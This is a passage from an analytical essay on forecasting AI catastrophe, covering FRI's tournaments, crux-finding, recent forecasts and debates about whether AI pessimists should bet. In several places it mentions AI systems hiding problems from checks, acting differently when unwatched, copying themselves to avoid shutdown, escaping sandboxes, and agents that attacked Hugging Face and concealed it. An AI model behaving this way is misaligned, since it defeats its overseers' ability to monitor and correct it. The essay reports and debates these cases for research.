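The last few participants get a flat fee because they could otherwise profit by misleading the final forecaster, who sees their answers. If earlier participants try to mislead, the new information from later participants should outweigh the attempt.

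Srinivasan and his coauthors prove that honesty is then an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that participants are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs, and then each receive independent information. Other equilibria also exist. Everyone could repeat the same number and earn nothing, or swap the meanings of yes and no. Srinivasan and his coauthors left testing the design on real people to future work.

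*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls the name a misnomer because participants predict their peers rather than trade with each other. It warns that an ordinary market that settled at its own final price would be a bubble with no underlying value. In one project on whether scientific findings would replicate, the organizers settled markets this way because the replications took too long. But the traders had expected the markets to settle on the actual replication results, so their accuracy is not evidence for the method.

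The assumption of a shared starting point fails for doom. Alice and Bob may have read the same arguments and still put the probability of doom at 60% and 0.1%. If Alice moves such a market from 1% to 50% and later participants move it back to 1%, she loses $64. She can profit only if later participants come to agree with her. Both methods can pay people while they are alive, but they pay for predicting opinion.

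### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A tournament can avoid this problem by scoring people on short-run questions and checking whether the most accurate forecasters hold different views about the long run. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting, tried this with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the rest of the century. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives their median estimates for all causes, and a later FRI report gives those for AI.

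| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% (AI experts) | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

Catastrophe here means that at least 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The participants could earn money by persuading each other, but few changed their minds. Several later blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies to written comments and having forgotten the question by then. According to one commenter, about half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

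The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This would favor the optimists if predicting other people's forecasts were a sign of good judgment about the world. But these participants may have predicted well partly because their own views were typical, so they could use their own answers to guess everyone else's.

The small numbers in the table are also fragile. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a million-fold. An FRI employee thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants because they were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks. Still, nobody has shown that superforecasters can distinguish a risk of 0.38% from one of 0.04%.

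### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, published that September, reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The first three rows below cover *benchmarks*, which are standard tests of AI ability. The percentages are the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

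| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level score at the mathematical olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Even Christiano, who lost the olympiad bet at 8%, had given that result more than three times the superforecasters' probability.

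The four results were not independent. Large language models improved faster than most people expected, and anyone who foresaw that would have done well on all four questions. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent gives about 65 in the experts' favor, but the combined ratio may be closer to 4 than to 65. That ratio is also evidence about who understood AI progress, which is a different question from who was right about doom.

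Over all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

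Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on those. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

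FRI then compared each person's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### How much the missing correlation can tell us

On these questions, superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts, and pessimists were no more accurate than optimists. This weakens a popular argument for optimism, that superforecasters should be trusted about extinction because they have the best records.

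FRI's study could easily have missed a real connection between forecasting skill and beliefs about doom, so it doesn't show that the two are unrelated. Suppose skill at forecasting AI has a correlation of 0.4 with beliefs about doom. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so the overall score might have a correlation of only 0.3 with that skill. The expected correlation between the score and beliefs about doom would then be about 0.12. With 169 people, chance alone can produce correlations as large as 0.15 in either direction, so a correlation of 0.12 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

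Counting only the AI questions wouldn't help much, because there were only four and their outcomes shared a cause. Someone who was simply enthusiastic about AI in 2022 would have scored well on all of them without being a skilled forecaster.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so the result will favor the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9 if he does and the superforecasters by about 1.1 if he doesn't. But like the AI questions already settled, this one tests views on AI progress much more than views on doom.

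### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

In 2023, FRI asked people who disagreed about AI risk to name near-term *cruxes*, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May, 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 people concerned about AI. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarize that person's views.

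They gave probabilities that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive would not count, and it wouldn't count in the prepaid bets either.

After eight weeks, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussions caused little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director,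 said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024) that there was no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours.

FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. They made quick forecasts on 33 of them and studied a few in more depth. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

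The two sides usually differed on which questions mattered most. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research and from whether major powers went to war, which might speed up investment in AI. The skeptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AIs seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects were weak cruxes for both sides, so a bet on economic growth like the one between MacAskill and Moll is unlikely to reveal much about doom, however good its terms are.

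One of the more informative questions for each group was whether people they respected would change their minds by 2030. This makes sense if new evidence is what changes their minds, but the question doesn't specify that evidence, so it gives the two sides nothing else to bet on.

### How to calculate the value of a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues use two measures. One is the *value of information*, which is how much one person can expect to learn from the answer to a question. In their example, someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and gives a 20% chance to a crux, an event that bears on her estimate. If the crux happens, her estimate will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their chances, has to be 25%, because otherwise she should change her estimate today.

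One way to measure how informative a crux is would be to calculate the share of a forecaster's uncertainty it removes on average, given that learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it. Uncertainty can be measured in bits, with zero for someone who is certain and one for someone at 50%. A forecaster at 25% has 0.81 bits. Once the crux is settled, she has 0.34 bits if she drops to 6.2% and 0.88 if she rises to 29.7%, which averages 0.77 when weighted by the probability of each outcome. The crux therefore removes about 5% of her uncertainty. At least half of the participants on each side had a crux that was this good or better.

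An event that would change someone's mind a lot can still be a poor crux if they think it very unlikely. Karger said that the skeptics gave the METR finding about a 1% chance, but that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. They saw it as a warning sign worth watching for, but didn't expect to learn from it.

The *value of discrimination* is how much the answer to a question should change the gap between two people's forecasts. Suppose Bob has the skeptics' numbers, while Alice gives catastrophe a 25% chance and the METR finding a 40% chance.

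| | Alice | Bob | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 40% | 1% | |
| Catastrophe, before the answer | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 points |
| Catastrophe, if METR finds the abilities | 32.5% | 1% | 31.5 points |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 20% | 0.09% | 19.9 points |

If the finding comes, they will be further apart in percentage points, even though Bob's estimate will have risen tenfold. The gap narrows only if the finding doesn't come and Alice lowers her estimate a little. If we give the finding a probability halfway between theirs, about 20%, the average gap afterwards is 22.3 points, so resolving the crux closes about a tenth of their disagreement.

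Alice and Bob don't expect this themselves. Using Alice's probability for the finding, the average gap will be 24.5 points, almost the same as today, with the small change coming from Bob. Using Bob's probability, it will be 20.0 points, with nearly all the change coming from Alice. Neither can expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction. If they gave the finding the same probability, the average gap wouldn't change at all, unless one answer made Bob more worried than Alice. Two people can therefore expect a crux to narrow the gap between them only if they disagree about how likely it is to happen. Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find such a disagreement.

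The skeptics' low estimates also limit how much any crux could be expected to narrow the disagreement. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of learning something that would raise their estimate to 1%, and at most a 0.4% chance of learning something that would raise it to 25%. FRI also points out that if a single question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. So the 5% figure is partly due to arithmetic, not just poor questions, though FRI had hoped for better ones and invited readers to suggest them.

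The figures also depend on what people imagine when they make conditional forecasts. When forecasters are asked how they would react if an AI resisted being shut down, a pessimist may picture an AI defying a powerful government, while an optimist may picture something that only technically meets the definition. They could then react to the real event quite differently from how they predicted.

Much of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030. Both sides thought there was about a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The skeptics saw a 30% chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. A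 bettor would have to wait a long time to find out which side was right about the timing.

### Forecasts of AI since 2025

More recent forecasts cover a shorter period but far more of the important progress in AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of these forecasts in October 2026, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

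In August 2025, Todd joined an FRI panel and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

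Forecasts of AI's economic effects were much more accurate than forecasts of its capabilities. Most people had expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. People who underestimate how quickly AI's capabilities will improve don't necessarily underestimate how quickly it will change the world, and doom depends on both.

The record of forecasting AI's abilities isn't uniformly bad, and some forecasters can evidently predict benchmarks well, at least when looking only a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but 20 points too low on one that tests hacking.

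Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best AI forecasting programs now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The low forecasts of catastrophe in Harford's article also came from AI forecasters, so they may have the same weakness.

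AI forecasters could eventually make the search for cruxes much easier, because they could evaluate thousands of candidates instead of 33. They would need to be good at conditional forecasts, such as how likely doom is if METR finds dangerous abilities. When FRI tested this about a year before Alexander's article, the AI forecasters were much worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI forecasters were still worse than the best humans.

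The faster progress should probably worry the skeptics somewhat. If they gave a low chance of catastrophe by 2100 partly because they expected AI to take centuries to become dominant, some of the risk they assigned to later centuries now belongs in this one. In 2023, they said most individual advances in AI's abilities would hardly change their estimates. But Rosenberg and colleagues asked about one event at a time, not about many surprising advances within a few years.

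## Is declining to make near-term predictions principled?

Some pessimists aren't surprised that FRI's participants found only weak near-term cruxes. They think people can know how the development of superintelligence will end without knowing what will happen on the way, so expecting doom doesn't lead to unusual forecasts for next year. Their critics reply that someone whose theory never leads to an unusual forecast probably doesn't understand AI as well as they think.

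### The exchange between Turner and the pessimists

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made this criticism sharply in late 2023 in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?*, a feedback thread on that discussion site. He was frustrated that people so rarely bet on extinction from AI or gave numbers for it. His own recent attempt to arrange a bet with Soares "went nowhere", and he thought Christiano had barely got further with Yudkowsky. He found their olympiad bet weak and unrelated to the real dispute, though he took Christiano much more seriously for being willing to bet. He also thought it was no coincidence that many standard ideas about alignment yield no testable predictions until AI takeoff has begun.

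Turner gave no terms for the bet with Soares, so onlookers can't tell whether either man turned down a fair offer.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders called this summary dishonest. The defender understood Yudkowsky to think that the path of AI progress is much harder to predict than where it ends. Similarly, someone could conclude from physics that humans would one day send a probe to the Moon, but not when, or what rockets would be able to do in five years. Because Christiano claimed to know that the path would be smooth, while Yudkowsky had never claimed to foresee yearly progress, the defender thought Christiano should list concrete predictions and let Yudkowsky bet against the whole portfolio. The defender added that Yudkowsky had spent many hours looking for terms for a bet.

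Turner thought this supported his own case. If Yudkowsky had no edge over ordinary forecasters, that was why he wouldn't bet. Turner objected that in the portfolio bet, only Christiano would commit himself, and Yudkowsky could judge the result by a private standard. He also gave no credit for the hours, arguing that a community that rewards people for trying will in practice reward them for *appearing* to try, and that bad actors could then wear their opponents down with talk.

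Turner said he would be happier with a formal proposal that gave both men a Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecaster's probability and what happened (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose Christiano gives ten events a 90% chance each and eight of them happen. His average score is 0.17, while someone who had said 80% would score 0.16. If his opponent gives no number, nobody can say whether 0.17 is good or bad. Turner is right to want scores for both men, but the discussion did produce some numbers, including Yudkowsky's 16% for the olympiad, and onlookers can score those whatever they think of his effort.

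Christiano had set a milder standard in 2021, in conversations that he and colleagues published. He said it would be fair and symmetrical if he and Yudkowsky agreed about everything observable and differed only about AGI. But he objected to Yudkowsky's repeated remark that people like Christiano get surprised by reality, arguing that anyone who says a way of reasoning fails in practice should be able to point to some future case where it will fail. Yudkowsky replied that he had been trying to soften the charge, because when he tried to reason in Christiano's style himself, it seemed to do badly even at explaining the past.

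Christiano's standard is better than Turner's because it doesn't require people with views about the distant future to have views about next year. It only forbids them from claiming a better record than their opponents while declining to make testable predictions.

### Predicting the end without the path

The pessimists' defence depends on three premises.

1. Someone who understands a mechanism can sometimes predict where a process will end without being able to predict its course.
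2. Building superintelligence with anything like present methods is such a process, and it ends in doom.
3. What happens along the way carries little information about whether it will end like that.

If all three are true, a pessimist can be confident of doom and still have nothing unusual to say about the next few years.

Some endpoints are easier to predict than the paths to them. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy calls from hard calls. It is a relatively easy call that people will eventually build something that physics allows, such as a flying machine or a Moon rocket, but a hard call when they will build it.

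The Moon rocket shows what can make such a prediction easy. In 1903, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for a rocket's top speed, which is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its full mass to its empty mass. Escaping from Earth takes about 11.2 kilometers per second, and burning hydrogen with oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.5. If we ignore air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb, the rocket has to weigh about 12 times as much full as empty, which is difficult to build but clearly possible. The equation could not be used to predict when this would happen. The first probe reached the Moon in 1959.

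But Tsiolkovsky was confident about a distant event because he relied on laws of motion that physicists had used to make accurate near-term predictions for two centuries. A list of easy predictions that came true also leaves out the ones that failed. For example, many people once expected supersonic passenger flights to be routine by now. Physics allows this, but airlines stopped offering them in 2003.

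### Is doom an easy call?

Soares compares AI doom to an amateur's loss to Magnus Carlsen to argue that both are predictable. We can use chess ratings to judge how confident to be about the chess game. Without knowing what moves Carlsen will play, we can forecast that a club player rated 1,500 will score roughly one point in 2,200 games against him, given his rating of about 2,840.

Carlsen is trying to beat the amateur, though, and optimists doubt that a superintelligence would be trying to beat us. Suppose everyone agrees that a superintelligence opposed to humanity would win 95% of the time. A pessimist who thinks there is a 90% chance that it would be opposed puts the chance of doom at about 86%, while an optimist who thinks there is a 2% chance puts it at about 2%. The chess comparison supports the 95% figure, but it doesn't help decide how likely a superintelligence is to oppose us,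 which depends on what goals training gives it.

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, pressed Yudkowsky on a related point in another of the 2021 dialogues. Yudkowsky's case relies on a general theory of how capable minds pursue goals, which he compared to thermodynamics. Someone who understands thermodynamics can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without finding the faulty part. Ngo asked what successful predictions the theory had made in advance, since that is how theories like thermodynamics earned such trust, and he remained unconvinced.

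Thermodynamics mostly predicts that certain things will never happen, and Soares makes a similar claim about AI. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, he argues that it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for AI to start succeeding at long tasks without also having more wants. This seems to be the sort of bold prediction Turner was asking for. But Soares means wanting in a "behaviorist sense", based on how the AI acts rather than what it feels. One person in the discussion thought the language models of the time, given the right training and software, already wanted things to some degree.

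If working steadily through a long task is enough to count as wanting, Soares's claim can't be proven wrong. Testing it would require a separate sign of wanting, such as whether an agent resists when someone cancels its task halfway. Testers could look for this now, because AI agents complete much longer tasks than they did in 2023. If the agents that can complete the longest tasks gave up their tasks as readily as other agents, that would be evidence against his claim.

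### Does the path carry information?

Even if doom were as predictable as Carlsen's win, events along the way could be hard to predict and still be very informative once they happen. A spectator who can't predict Carlsen's tenth move can still count the pieces after it. If the amateur is a queen ahead, the spectator should become less sure that Carlsen will win, and should wonder whether the player is really Carlsen. To justify declining all near-term tests, a pessimist has to argue that AI offers no intermediate evidence comparable to a piece count.

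Yudkowsky tried to argue something like this in 2021, using the Wright brothers' airplane as an example. Earlier machines didn't fly, and then one did. Historians can fit the flight into a grand story about travel, but he didn't think people at the time could have used such a story to predict it. He expected AGI to just happen one day too. Ajeya Cotra replied on Christiano's behalf that the equivalent of the first flight had *already* happened. In Christiano's view, early neural networks were like the Wright Flyer, and AI was now going through something like the decades of investment that turned the Flyer into an airliner. If so, today's AI is an early version of the dangerous kind, and people should be able to learn a great deal by studying it.

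Turner's position is close to Christiano's. He thought there was at least a 50% chance that transformative AI would be a natural outgrowth of language models with some added software, and he used the same theories for present and future AI. He said his beliefs about alignment difficulty changed from week to week as results came in. He then listed findings that he thought contradicted the pessimists' ideas:

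- If human goals are laborious and fragile to specify, it should have been extremely hard to make GPT-4 helpful, but it wasn't.
- If an AI's reasoning about itself is a deep unsolved problem, *constitutional AI*, in which a model judges possible training examples against written principles, should have worked badly. It worked well.
- If intelligence and goals come as a package, researchers shouldn't be able to change one without damaging the other. But they could make a model less sycophantic by adjusting patterns of activity inside it, with little apparent loss of ability.
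- If training favors a single simple goal, a maze-solving network that Turner's team examined should have contained one. They found several redundant representations of the square it was heading for.

Most of these are weaker evidence than they look because Turner himself worked out afterwards what the pessimists should have expected. An exception is the result about adjusting a model's internal activity, which Turner says he predicted in a conversation with another LessWrong user, Oliver Habryka, who expected the opposite. That was a real disagreement about a near-term result, and the pessimist was wrong, though neither seems to have published a probability beforehand.

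Pessimists had also put some of their views in writing before GPT-4. MIRI's paper *The Value Learning Problem* warned that a machine could understand what its designers intended and still not act on it. In an old LessWrong discussion, someone argued that a method for keeping cleaning robots from breaking vases would probably stop helping at some point as AI advanced from such robots to superintelligence. Both statements are consistent with GPT-4 being helpful, but neither predicts that an AI like it would be easy to make helpful. Another participant in the 2023 thread complained that almost nobody had predicted this at the time. He had followed the debate since 2019 and had expected making such an AI helpful to take much more work than it did.

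In another reply to Turner, a commenter argued that a theory of Go shouldn't lose credit for bad predictions about chess. The standard worries about alignment concern the world after AGI, so the commenter thought people should judge them by the quality of the arguments. The commenter accepted that correct predictions about present AI shouldn't count in favor of the theory behind these worries either.

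Declining to make near-term predictions is consistent with predicting doom, but it leaves pessimists with a difficult choice. If doom follows from how training shapes an AI's goals, researchers can study that process today, and pessimists should be able to say something about the results in advance. If the dangerous mechanism starts only with superintelligence, today's experiments can't test it, so they can't support it either. The dispute about betting therefore depends mainly on whether developments before superintelligence are evidence about the outcome. Pessimists who say they aren't give up most of the evidence that could ever persuade someone who doubts their arguments that doom is easy to predict.

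### Problems that stay hidden

Habryka gave Turner a different reason for having few near-term predictions. He expects both people and AI systems to hide problems, partly because whatever gets past the existing checks survives. He expects AI to look great "until it explodes", and he compared the request for predictions to being asked for predictions about FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that looked healthy until it collapsed in 2022.

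Turner answered that a theory on which anything can happen before the explosion should lose to one that makes sharper predictions. He is right about such theories. If one person gives each of ten possible outcomes 10% and another gives 50% to the one that occurs, the likelihood ratio favors the second person 5 to 1. But Habryka was predicting that AI would look good, as Turner did, rather than saying anything could happen, and he thought they would score equally well.

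The table shows what different statements would allow a pessimist to claim later, if an optimist has given a 5% chance that next year's models will seriously misbehave in public.

| Pessimist's forecast of misbehavior | Ratio if the models behave well | Ratio if they misbehave |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 15% | 1.1 for the optimist | 3 for the pessimist |
| No number | Unknown | Unknown |

In the top row, both sides consider good behavior equally likely, so neither good nor bad behavior is evidence about the pessimist's view. If she wants bad behavior to count in her favor, she has to say beforehand that her view makes it more likely, and then each year without it has to count slightly against her. She can't say after a good year that the problems are hidden and then claim that a bad year proves her right.

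Habryka seems to accept this, writing that if humanity is still alive in 20 or 30 years, that will definitely count against his view. Suppose his view implies an 80% chance of doom within 25 years and the optimists' view implies 2%, each with a constant annual risk. Surviving all 25 years would favor the optimists' view by a factor of 4.9, surviving a single year by less than 1.07, and surviving the three years since he wrote by about 1.2.

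The comparison with FTX also suggests a quicker test. While the company still appeared to be thriving, an auditor with access to its bank accounts would have found that customers' money was missing. People who suspected fraud could have predicted that finding without knowing when FTX would collapse. Similarly, someone who thinks AIs hide their problems has a reason not to predict how they will behave in public, but should be able to predict what researchers will find when they look inside a model or convince it that nobody is watching.

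In the same discussion, another pessimist was asked when training on human ratings would stop working. He expected it to fail for AIs that are opaque, act largely on their own, and understand their own situation very well. He thought such AIs would be too smart to fail by stupidly following the letter of a request. This is a prediction even though he gave no date. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 fit it fairly well because many hid what they had done, but less well if LeCun is right that they did exactly what they were asked to do.

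He also agreed that humanity would probably be fine if such training kept working up to the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. With the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, AI has done mathematics that von Neumann never did, and people can still get AI to do mostly what they want. The condition isn't met, because he meant general intelligence rather than mathematics, and developers now use much more than human ratings. But AI has moved some way toward a result that he said would reassure him, so his credence in doom should probably have fallen a little.

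### Secrecy, time and unfair challenges

Pessimists also have practical reasons for declining to predict. For example, a good prediction could help the companies they want to slow down. If Yudkowsky knew which idea would replace the transformer, betting on that idea would draw their attention to it. MIRI has taken this kind of risk seriously since at least 2018, when it decided to keep most of its new research private by default.

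A pessimist can get around this by publishing a *hash*, a short string of characters that a program computes from a text. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. When the pessimist later releases the text, anyone can rerun the program and check that it gives the same string. The pessimist should add random characters to the text so that nobody can test guesses, and should say how many predictions there are, because someone who publishes a hundred hashes could reveal only the predictions that came true. The reason for secrecy applies only to predictions about how to make AI more capable, since saying how often next year's models will lie to their users reveals nothing useful.

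The time it takes to find a bet is a better excuse for declining. Yudkowsky and Christiano talked for many hours, and each could expect to gain only about a twentieth of a bit from the olympiad bet. Yudkowsky thought they were trying to bet too early. He wanted to start from their different pictures of the last days before the end and work back to what each implied about the present. That is a sensible way to look for a crux, but it doesn't explain why someone can't spend five minutes assigning probabilities to events on a list that other people have drawn up.

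One commenter compared demands for immediate, well-defined bets to "tactical social attacks", though he thought people didn't intend them that way. He argued that if there is no clear warning before it is too late, the pessimist will lose any bet on a warning, and refusing the bet looks bad. He admitted that he was defensive about this and that his own theory made no predictions that could be tested before takeoff.

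The complaint is fair when the optimist chooses the event. If an optimist offers even money that no AI will kill a thousand people next year, most pessimists will expect to lose. But the pessimist can ask for different odds. If she gives such a disaster a 3% chance and the optimist gives it 0.1%, she can stake $1 against his $99 and expect to gain $2. She will probably lose her dollar, but an onlooker who knows the odds won't think less of her for it.

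### New facts and old ones

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos addressed this kind of dispute in the 1970s. He noticed that scientists rarely drop a theory when an observation contradicts it. They keep its central claims, which he called the hard core, and change a surrounding assumption. He thought this was reasonable as long as the changes led to predictions of *new* facts and some of those predictions came true. He called such a research programme progressive. He called a programme degenerating if its defenders only explained facts after other people had found them.

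The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice defended Newton's laws by proposing an unseen planet. When Uranus strayed from the path those laws required, he calculated where a planet pulling on it should be, and in 1846 an astronomer in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that spot. Mercury also strayed, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, which he called Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades and never found it. Einstein explained Mercury's path in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

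The claim that AI hides its problems lets pessimists keep their core beliefs even though most AI behaves well. It could turn out to be right, like Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune, or wrong, like his prediction of Vulcan. If pessimists also use it to predict which hidden problems researchers will find, in which models and roughly how often, they are doing what Le Verrier did in both cases. If they use it only to explain why nobody has found anything yet, they are doing worse than he did with Vulcan, because he told people where to look.

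The optimists also protect their position by assuming that bad behavior comes from careless engineering. LeCun made this assumption when he blamed the Hugging Face attack on badly designed sandboxes. The assumption would be somewhat more credible if he predicted that agents in well-designed sandboxes will stop trying to get out. Without a prediction like that, he can use it to explain any incident.

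Lakatos thought a person could rationally stick with a degenerating research programme, since some recover, and he wanted people to be lenient with young programmes. But he insisted that supporters admit how badly their programme was doing. By that standard, a pessimist may keep believing in doom without any successful near-term predictions, but shouldn't expect other people to be impressed.

### Checking the record

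The arguments above suggest some questions to ask about anyone who declines to bet.

*Do they claim credit for near-term events?* Someone who says that the path isn't evidence about the end should be as unmoved by bad news as by good news. Soares fails this check. He compares himself to someone who can't predict Carlsen's moves, yet in October 2026 he cited the Hugging Face attack in support of his argument. He has a partial defence, because the book he wrote with Yudkowsky in 2025 includes a story about an AI that escapes from its developer. But the book doesn't offer the story as a forecast, and Soares doesn't seem to have published a probability for an event like the attack. Yudkowsky wanted credit too. In 2021, he hoped a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would let him say "SEE!" to others while there was still a year or two left. Turner is also at fault, because he claims credit for several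 results that he never asked his opponents to predict.

Several people on both sides have named observations that would lower their confidence. Yudkowsky named some that would favor Christiano. Besides the gigantic training runs, he said he would be surprised if ordinary good programmers came to earn $20 million a year. Christiano named signs that would favor Yudkowsky, such as AI that could completely replace human programmers while investment in improving it stayed small. These signs are about takeoff and bear only indirectly on doom. Habryka's 20 or 30 years of survival bears directly on doom but would take decades to observe. Among the optimists, the skeptics in FRI's project said they would become ten times as worried if METR found that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. LeCun, who has no concerns "at all", doesn't seem to have named anything comparable.

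Nora Belrose, an AI researcher on the optimists' side, made a claim that is even harder to test. A reader commenting on *AI #47*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, quoted her as saying that an alien mind is about as likely to appear in a neural network as a *Boltzmann brain* is to appear in a gas at rest. A Boltzmann brain is a working brain that forms when particles fall into place by chance, and its probability is far below 1 in 10⁵⁰. Someone who really held that view could see a test result that was a million times more likely if an alien mind were present, and would still put the chance of one below 1 in 10⁴⁴. Belrose was presumably exaggerating, but neither she nor Yudkowsky, in his scornful reply, said what to look for. The reader thought both were overconfident.

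*Do they accept conditional bets or bets on a portfolio?* Yudkowsky agreed in principle to bet against Christiano's trends but doubted they could settle the terms. Habryka told Turner he would be happy to look for bets and expected them to disagree about plenty of things. Turner offered to bet on more experiments like those he had listed. At least one person on each side was therefore willing to bet, and Turner's failed attempt with Soares is weak evidence about pessimists in general.

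Yudkowsky's record on near-term predictions is mixed. He bet against AlphaGo in 2016 and lost, but he did better than Christiano on whether an AI would win olympiad gold, giving it twice the probability. That is roughly what one would expect from someone with no special insight into the path AI will take, and his defender didn't claim he had any. LeCun has done worse on at least one famous occasion. He said in a podcast interview in January 2022 that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. This doesn't show that he is wrong about doom, and FRI found no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. But it makes his expertise a weaker reason to accept his lack of concern.

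Pessimists have good reason to decline bets on revenue, benchmark scores and the date of the next breakthrough, because their theory isn't about those things. Marcus's complaint that nobody has explained exactly how a superintelligence would kill everyone is weaker than it sounds, since a chess player can be sure of losing to a much stronger opponent without knowing how. But Turner is right that pessimists should be able to predict something about the goals and hidden behavior of the AIs people are building now, because MIRI itself argues that anything like present methods will produce the wrong goals. If a pessimist who holds that view won't give a probability even for what researchers will find inside next year's models, it is reasonable to trust the theory somewhat less.

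Declining to make near-term predictions should lower an onlooker's confidence in a theory only slightly, because busy or cautious people with good theories also decline to give numbers. If people with weak theories are 1.5 times as likely to decline as people with good ones, an onlooker who gave the theory a 10% chance should lower it to about 7%. The same reasoning applies to an optimist who won't say what researchers would have to find to worry him.
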